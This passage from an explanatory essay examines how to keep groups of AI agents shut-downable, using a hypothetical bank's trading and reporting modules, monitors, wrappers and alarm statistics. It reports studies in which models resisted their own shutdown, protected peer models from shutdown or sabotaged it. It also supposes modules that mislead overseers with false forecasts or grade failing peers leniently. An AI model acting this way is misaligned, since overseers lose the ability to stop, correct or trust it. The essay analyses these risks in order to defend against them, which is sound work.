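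The most important assumption for a wrapper is that the agents can override the manager. If only the wrapper can launch campaigns, the row and the column for acting disappear. Four cells remain, and in their only equilibrium both agents wait. In the bank's system, a gateway that holds the credentials for the trading account likewise prevents D and F from acting on their own.

This removes the opportunity to override the person but leaves the incentive to do so. Agent 1 would still benefit if the manager became less likely to run only campaign 2, so it might give her a misleadingly bad forecast for that campaign. Soares and colleagues advise against building a system that has a reason to resist its creators but lacks the means, because a very intelligent system might find means that nobody had foreseen. That is a good argument against relying on the gateway alone, but the gateway is still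 worth having because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable agent will have no incentive to resist.

It is also uncertain how well the game describes real modules. Its agents calculate expected payoffs exactly, know each other's beliefs and keep those beliefs fixed. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on language models refused shutdown in order to finish a task, so resistance to shutdown is a real possibility. But those experiments do not show that the agents were weighing the value of a person's judgement. The game shows that testing single modules cannot guarantee a corrigible group, but not how often real groups will fail.

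### Which divisions keep payoffs separate?

Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that payoffs are approximately additive. One can measure the departure from additivity by the interaction

I = (value of both actions together) − u₁ − u₂

When module 2 acts, module 1's contribution is then u₁ + I. If I is a constant c, module 1 will still wait as long as

|μ₁ + c| ≤ σ₁² / 2β

With σ₁ and β both equal to 1, a module with a mean of 0.4 fails if c is 0.15, because 0.55 is above the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive result "knife-edge" for this reason, and they are right about a guarantee meant to cover every corrigible agent. But a module with a mean of 0.2 stays within the limit for any c between −0.7 and 0.3. For modules well inside the limit, a small interaction does no harm, so approximate additivity is a sensible aim.

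The bank's total profit would be nearly the sum of D's and F's profits if D traded European shares and F traded Asian ones, each with its own budget and loss limit. If D and F drew on one budget, they would be in the same position as the two advertising agents. The payoffs would be even further from additive if D bought shares and F sold the futures contract that offset the risk, because neither trade is worth much to the bank without the other.

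Separate budgets are not always enough. The bank might survive a loss of $6 million from either module but not from both at once. The modules' profits would then be additive, but the value of those profits to the bank would not be. Each module would need a loss limit low enough for the bank to survive their worst combined loss.

Dividing work into narrow tasks often makes the modules' payoffs depend on each other. The bank's reporting system has separate modules for search, parsing and analysis, and each is nearly useless without the rest. To make the payoffs additive, the bank could have each module produce a whole report on a different company, but every module would then need all three skills. Designers may have to choose between narrow modules and independent payoffs.

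In a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues say that individually corrigible agents remain corrigible in the extreme case where neither action has any value alone, but they leave the proof to a longer version of the paper. This claim is hard to reconcile with their rule if the person makes mistakes. Suppose two such actions together have an expected value of 1, with σ and β both equal to 1. When one agent acts, the other agent's action contributes the full 1. This is above the limit of 0.5, so under that rule the other agent should act without asking. Until the proof is available, designers should not assume that a chain of interdependent modules is safe.

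Where two actions interact strongly, the bank could put both under one module, as the comparison with a single agent suggests. It could also have the wrapper present linked actions to the overseer to accept or reject together. In the advertising example, this would rule out the outcome each agent tries to avoid, in which the manager runs only the other campaign. But she could no longer run just the better one.

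### What modules learn from interruptions

The off-switch game concerns a single decision, but agents that learn from experience can also become harder to stop over time. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring the highest numerical rewards. If operators often stop a robot near a certain doorway, the robot may learn to avoid it, or to disable its stop button if it can.

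In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent as one that does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. More precisely, it should learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents this as a new approach to corrigibility.

Some common learning methods already qualify if the agent explores enough. One is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After an action leads to reward r and a new situation y, the method moves its estimate towards

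r + γ max Q(y, a′)

where γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in y. The formula uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. If an operator interrupts the agent at that point, the estimate is unaffected. A related method called Sarsa uses the next action that the agent really takes, so interruptions influence what it learns, but a simple change corrects this.

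When several agents are learning, one can learn from interruptions to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes control to brake, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because it then arrives sooner. Adam's brake still works, but he no longer dares to use it, even on a snowy road. Giving each car its own safe learning method designed for a single agent would not prevent this.

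Optimal behaviour for one agent depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the original definition. Under theirs, interruptions must leave the agents free to explore every action in every situation, and must not change how an agent updates its estimates after a given action. They then compared agents that observe everyone's actions with agents that observe only their own.

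Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet the new definition with methods such as Q-learning, because they can tell when a poor result came from another agent's behaviour. But they have much more to learn in a large system. Ten modules with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations of actions to learn about in every situation. The modules would also need information about each other that a cautious designer might want to withhold.

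Agents that observe only their own actions can fail even in a very simple game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. An interruption forces agent a to choose 0 and agent b to choose 1. If b has come to favour 1, then a's choice of 0 earns a point only when b is exploring at random, happens to pick 0 and escapes interruption. The chance of this is

(ε/2)(1 − θ)

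where ε is the chance that b explores and θ is the chance of an interruption. If ε is 0.2, the chance is 10 per cent without interruptions, but only 5 per cent if operators interrupt b half the time. What a learns about its own action depends on how often people interrupt b.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by sending every agent a signal whenever one is interrupted, and having them all ignore that step. A wrapper is well placed to send the signal because it carries out the pauses.

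However, the proof assumes that an interruption depends on the situation and the chosen actions, not on how those actions turn out. If the overseer usually pauses D just after a trade goes wrong, discarding the interrupted steps would remove many of D's losses from its training data, and D would underestimate the risk of its trades.

The results cover agents that store their estimates in tables and can observe the whole situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. Safe interruptibility also would not restrain an agent that can work out from general knowledge that a switch threatens its goal, because it could resist an interruption without ever having experienced one. A module that the developer has frozen learns nothing while it works, although its records may still be used to train the next version.

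### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a more radical idea, which is to give the AI the primary goal of getting itself shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. This is meant to protect against systems that turn out to be more capable than their makers expected. People make shutdown hard enough that a system of acceptable ability gives up trying and does its work instead, while a more capable system reaches the off switch and stops.

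Conitzer proposes two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one, and the off switch is just outside it but still within the outer one, which people make as strong as they can. Every worrying ability should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if people worry that the AI might gain free access to the web, they can set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the AI visits it. The AI would then use its web access to reach the off switch and shut itself down before using that access for anything else.

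Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, also value this tripwire effect. The main objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that an agent that wants to be shut down may manipulate or threaten people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious. It needs attention in a modular system, because a module that cannot reach a switch of its own can usually set off the wrapper's alarms. If D wanted to be stopped, placing the same order repeatedly would be an effective way to do it.

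Another objection is that the AI might create other AI systems before it shuts down, to make sure that it stays off. Conitzer's AI might release uncontrolled systems because it values its own shutdown so highly, whereas Soares and colleagues' construction agent built machines that nobody could stop because it placed no value on their obedience. Conitzer suggests rewarding a quick shutdown that has little effect on the world, and making the switch simple and reliable so that the AI has less reason to want helpers. Both measures reduce the risk, but "little effect" is hard to specify precisely.

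Conitzer raises a problem for AIs in general that also applies to a system of modules. An AI that wants to be shut down might first help other AIs that want the same, reasoning that if it helps them, similar AIs will probably help it. Modules that are copies of one model would be in very similar positions, so D might try to shut down the module that was about to sell an offsetting futures contract, which would leave the bank with the risk. Conitzer suggests wording the goal so that shutdown counts only if it happens without help from other AIs.

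He also lists the assumptions needed to prove that the method prevents dangerous AI. Every dangerous level of ability must be above a level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. People must test a system between those two levels before they build a more powerful one. That system must press the switch immediately, and people must then stop building stronger ones. He recognises that these are strong assumptions, and the last depends on developers resisting the temptation to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

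The assumption about ability is especially doubtful for a collection of modules. If a dangerous ability arises only when several modules work together, each module may be unable to escape its own sandbox, in which case none will press its switch. The bank could put one sandbox around the whole system, with a switch that stops everything, but then any module that escaped could halt all the others in the middle of their work.

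*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes a way to make a single agent accept shutdown by building it from subagents, each of which plans as if a different instruction were going to arrive. With one button, for example, one subagent could plan for a press and another for no press. The combined agent is meant to follow the button without trying to influence it. The scheme needs a different subagent for each possible sequence of instructions, so a button that people could press or leave alone at each of ten moments would require up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subagents.

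## Is the wrapper itself a weak point?

Nobody can yet guarantee that a group of capable modules will accept shutdown, so the wrapper has to keep them within limits. Engineers can check how a simple wrapper behaves in every case, but it may let harmful work through because it cannot judge what the work means. A wrapper capable of judging this may itself be the kind of general AI that was hard to oversee in the first place.

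Suppose the bank wants to sell its shares in a shipping company, and A writes a report urging clients to buy them. A simple wrapper can confirm that the report came from A, has the right format and contains no client's account number. To recognise the conflict of interest, a supervisor would have to know what the bank owns, how a client would read the report and what the law forbids. A general language model might manage that. But if the same model also read every message, granted the permissions and held the stop control, it would have more power than any of the modules. Another AI could supervise it, but that AI would need supervision too.

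### A guard that does not need to understand

Computer security has had an answer to this since 1972, when the consultant James P. Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Nobody could examine every program those people might run, so Anderson proposed checking each attempt by a program to use a file or a device against a list of what it was allowed to use. The part that does this is called a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, check every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

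None of these conditions requires the monitor to work out a program's goal. If B has no permission to open clients' files, the monitor refuses B's request whether B is following a hidden instruction, making a mistake or carrying out a plan no engineer would have thought of. A simple monitor can therefore restrain a far more capable module.

These conditions are hard to meet, however. If A can edit the list of permissions, the monitor is not tamper-proof. If D can read a file containing an old password that still works for the trading account, it can send orders to the exchange without going through the monitor, which then cannot enforce the limits on those orders.

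The monitor is also hard to keep small. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. A program that only compares requests with a list could be much shorter, but the bank's wrapper also delivers messages, keeps logs and tracks delegated work, all of which add code. The designers could put only the permission check and the stop control in a small verified core, and treat the rest of the wrapper as one more part that might fail.

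Even a perfect proof shows only that the code matches its specification. If the bank meant to let D trade only shares but wrote a rule that also allows options, a verified monitor will approve every options trade.

### What a simple monitor can block

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that only watches a program's actions and halts the program before a forbidden one can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point. Such a monitor can enforce the bank's $10 million limit on its holding in one company, because a particular order would take the holding over the limit. It can't enforce a rule that D must eventually offset its risk, because D could always place the second order later. The bank can fix this rule by adding a deadline of, say, two seconds. The monitor can then detect that D is late, but another program has to place the missing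 order.

Rules about secrets are even harder to enforce. Whether C's table reveals a client's identity depends on how the table would have looked if the client had been someone else, but the monitor has access only to the actual table. It can block all free text as a precaution, but that also blocks useful warnings.

| What a module does | Can a simple monitor block it? |
|---|---|
| D orders shares that would break the $10 million limit | Yes, by keeping a running total |
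| B asks to open the bank's client files | Yes, by checking its permissions |
| D fails to place an offsetting order | It can detect this after a deadline, but cannot place the order |
| C hints at a client's identity in the wording of a note | Only by banning free text |
| D buys shares within its limits for a foolish reason | No, but the limits cap the loss |
| A writes misleading advice in the correct format | No |

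The monitor is therefore best at limiting the size of harms that come from money, access or speed. It does little about harm from words, which are most of what the bank's reporting system produces.

The bank could combine the two kinds of supervisor. A language model would read A's reports and could tell the monitor to hold one back, but it could not release a report, grant a permission or change a rule. The model might hold back a good report or miss a bad one, but neither mistake would give any module more access. This removes the worst part of the dilemma, because the most capable component no longer has the most power. But for harms that only the model could recognise, the bank would still depend on a judgement that nobody can verify.

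### One part that reaches every other

Engineers call a part like the wrapper a single point of failure, because an intruder who takes it over may get the trading account, the clients' files and the log that would have exposed him. Taking over B would get him access only to the web.

An honest mistake in the wrapper can also do a lot of damage. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software for Windows, which crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate. The software could do this because it had deep access to every machine it protected, and the bank's wrapper would have similar access to its modules. With expiring permissions, a crash in the wrapper would halt every module, even one halfway through a pair of linked trades.

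A fault that loosens the limits on the modules is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed. Suppose an engineer enters the $10 million limit in cents and the monitor reads the number as dollars. Every trading module now has a limit of $1 billion. No alarm sounds, and the modules work normally until one makes a very large purchase.

The bank can reduce the wrapper's reach without giving up control. It can keep the key to the trading account in a separate device that accepts only orders that have the wrapper's approval and fall below a fixed ceiling. It can send the log to a machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletions. It can also ask its broker to enforce a separate limit, which would still apply if something inside the bank were wrong by a factor of 100.

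Designers could also duplicate the wrapper, but the benefit depends on how the copies share authority. Suppose each copy wrongly approves 1 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One wrapper | 1% | 1% |
| Two, and both must approve | 0.01% | 1.99% |
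| Two, and either may approve | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three, and two must approve | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three identical copies of the wrapper would mainly protect the bank against broken hardware and power cuts, because a mistake like the limit in cents would be in every copy. Separately written wrappers would protect against more, though they would still share some mistakes.

Copies of the wrapper also have to agree. Suppose two wrappers in different buildings can each renew a permission, and the cable between them breaks. If an overseer tells one wrapper to withdraw D's permissions, the other doesn't receive the instruction and goes on renewing them. If the bank has three wrappers and D needs renewals from two, a single wrapper that missed the instruction can't keep D running. But the wrappers then need extra code to settle disagreements and to bring a restarted copy up to date. Such code is notoriously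 difficult to write, and it makes the verified core larger.

Dividing authority between people adds less software. The bank could let any one of several overseers pause the system, require two of them to restart it, and give a separate team the power to change the rules. One careless or bribed employee could then stop the bank's trading for an afternoon but could not remove the limits on the modules. If the second overseer is often hard to reach, though, staff will be tempted to share passwords.

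The bank would probably be better off with one small monitor, an identical spare, an outside limit at the broker and divided authority over the rules than with three elaborate wrappers. It would still be exposed to any bug the monitor and its spare share, so it would make sense to spend the saved effort on checking that one program.

### AI systems told to stop other AI systems

When there is too much work for people to review, the bank may want an AI module to decide when to stop the others, or even to stop them itself. Several experiments in 2026 give reasons for caution. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all seven models in a study by Potter and colleagues sometimes protected another model from shutdown, and that one did so in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good working history with the other. A replication on five models found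 the same general pattern, but the four models given further tests protected a human employee from dismissal about as often as they protected an AI. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (ICML 2026), found that the presence of a peer raised the rate at which models resisted their own shutdown from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (September 2026) found that agents working in groups sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs across 17 models, against 8.4 per cent in control runs.

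Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), which introduces an interview with a researcher whose team worked on the study, wrongly describes the last figure as 38 per cent of AI agents sabotaging their own shutdown. It is the share of runs in which agents sabotaged a shutdown to protect a partner.

The sabotage rate also depended heavily on the circumstances. Sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced it but did not end it. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably, and giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated it. That last result should not reassure the bank much, because sabotage rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown, as a supervisor's task would. The other results suggest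 that the bank could easily reduce the risk by pausing modules often, as a matter of routine, and by using a supervisor that has never worked with them.

Critics doubt that such experiments reveal much about ordinary use. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind published research in March 2026 on earlier tests in which models had schemed to avoid shutdown. The researchers traced most of that behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without such language, which companies hardly ever use in practice. Dawn Song, who led the study by Potter and colleagues, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Knecht and colleagues gave their agents no job to finish before the shutdown, so this criticism does not explain their result.

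Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a similar doubt about tests of single agents. In the most comprehensive test he found, three of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. But the resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, and also when they explained the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad concludes that people should make shutdown requests clear and explain them, and that the tests are weak evidence of whether an agent would resist while causing a catastrophe. Nobody seems to have checked whether equally clear explanations would work on agents in groups. The partial success of a ban on interference suggests that they would help, though a ban is different from an explanation.

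The settings may have shaped the results in other ways. The scenarios in the study by Potter and colleagues took place in a fictional company, and the models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents supplied by the researchers. A model may treat this as a story and act as a loyal colleague would. It may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, so the direction of the error is unknown. The exact rates are also not very stable. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates in the repeat experiments differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

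Researchers are developing more realistic tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that adds a shutdown request to records of ordinary work, including real programming sessions, and gives the agent a way to verify that the request is genuine. The method also checks how easily models can recognise the result as a test. It covers seven models, but it measures whether an agent stops when told to, not whether a supervisor will stop another agent.

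Without waiting for the answer, the bank can limit the AI supervisor to reporting what it finds and have an ordinary program withdraw the permissions. The supervisor would then have no stop control to sabotage, but it could still give a failing module a good review. The bank can test for this by planting faults whose correct grade it already knows, and by comparing the grades the supervisor gives when a low grade would lead to a shutdown with those it gives when grades have no consequences. It should also run the test with the other modules present, since Agrawal and colleagues showed that agents that defer to people when alone may not do so when they are together.

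A supervisor from a different model family would also help somewhat, but Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that developers rarely choose one.

### One real alarm in a hundred

Even an honest and accurate supervisor can overwhelm the people who depend on it. Suppose the bank's modules place 10,000 orders a day and one of them is dangerous. The supervisor raises an alarm for 99 per cent of dangerous orders and for only 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it will raise

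- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 real alarms
- 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 false alarms

so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

or about one in 100. The supervisor is right about 99 per cent of orders and wrong about 99 per cent of alarms, because harmless orders are so much more common.

If the supervisor caught every dangerous order, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would raise that share to about half.

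An easier way to achieve this is to have a second supervisor check each alarm before a person sees it. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, only about one false alarm a day would reach that person, and about half of the alarms they see would be real. Together, the two supervisors would catch 98 per cent of dangerous orders instead of 99. In practice they would share some mistakes, so more false alarms would get through.

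At five minutes each, 101 alarms a day would take one overseer about eight and a half hours. She would find about one real danger a day and dismiss everything else. She would probably not examine the ninetieth alarm as carefully as the first. If after a few months she recognised only half of the real dangers, the bank would stop about 50 per cent of dangerous orders, even though the supervisor detects 99 per cent.

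A less sensitive supervisor could therefore make the bank safer. If the bank adjusts it to catch only 80 per cent of dangerous orders, with false alarms for 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, the overseer gets about 11 alarms a day. If she has time to examine them properly and recognises 90 per cent of the real ones, the bank stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of dangerous orders. The overseer's figures are invented, but the bank could measure the actual ones by planting test orders. Airports do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays, which also helps keep screeners alert.

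The bank could stop every suspicious order automatically and spare the overseer, but needless stops cost money too. There are about 101 false alarms for every real one, so this policy pays only if

cost of a dangerous order > 101 × cost of a needless stop

If a needless stop costs $1,000 in missed trades, automatic stops are worthwhile against dangers that would cost the bank more than about $101,000. For smaller dangers, the bank would do better to delay the order briefly or reduce its size. The threshold is higher when a stop can itself do harm, such as when it happens between two linked trades.

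All this assumes that the supervisor checks only orders. If it checked every action of 200 modules, each acting twice a second, it would raise about four alarms a second. A rule like OpenAI's, which pauses the work if nobody dismisses a serious alert within 30 minutes, is practical only if serious alerts are rare. At that rate, it would keep the system paused almost all the time.

### Pressure to loosen the controls

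Staff who deal with false alarms all day will ask for fewer of them, and so will the traders whose orders are late. Some of their requests will be sensible, as the less sensitive supervisor shows. But a change that improves safety can look the same for years as one that only saves money. Suppose loosening a rule raises the expected rate of serious losses from one a century to one every five years. The savings would appear in the accounts every quarter, while about 82 per cent of years would still pass without such a loss, and each of those years would seem to confirm that the old rule was too strict.

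Competition makes this worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that people designed today's institutions assuming that human-speed oversight would be enough. It predicts that some institutions will mix people and AI, and others will consist only of agents, wherever agents are faster or cheaper. This is a forecast, but the mechanism is familiar. If a rival bank stops holding suspicious orders for review and earns more as a result, the cautious bank must accept lower profits or find another advantage to offset the delay.

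Thorstad calls the performance lost to a safety measure its "safety tax", and argues that the proposed technical solutions to the shutdown problem have a high one. He therefore wants better evidence of how much AI systems resist shutdown before anyone decides that the loss is worth accepting. His objection concerns changes to the agents themselves. A wrapper leaves their abilities alone, but it has its own safety tax in delays, staffing and needless stops. A manager can remove much of this tax in an afternoon by editing a few numbers, which is not true of a change to a model's training. The wrapper is therefore easier to improve, but also easier to weaken.

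People also weaken controls for reasons unrelated to rivals. Turning off monitoring, as OpenAI did for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, may seem harmless to people who see the work as only a test.

The bank can make hasty changes harder. The trading desk profits from looser limits, so it should not be able to set them. Any exception should expire on a fixed date, so that someone has to argue for renewing it, and staff should run the planted orders before and after each change to see what the bank now misses. These measures don't remove the incentive to loosen limits, because the bank's directors can overrule the safety team. A regulator could require the same minimum checks of every bank, so that no bank it regulates would gain an advantage by dropping them.
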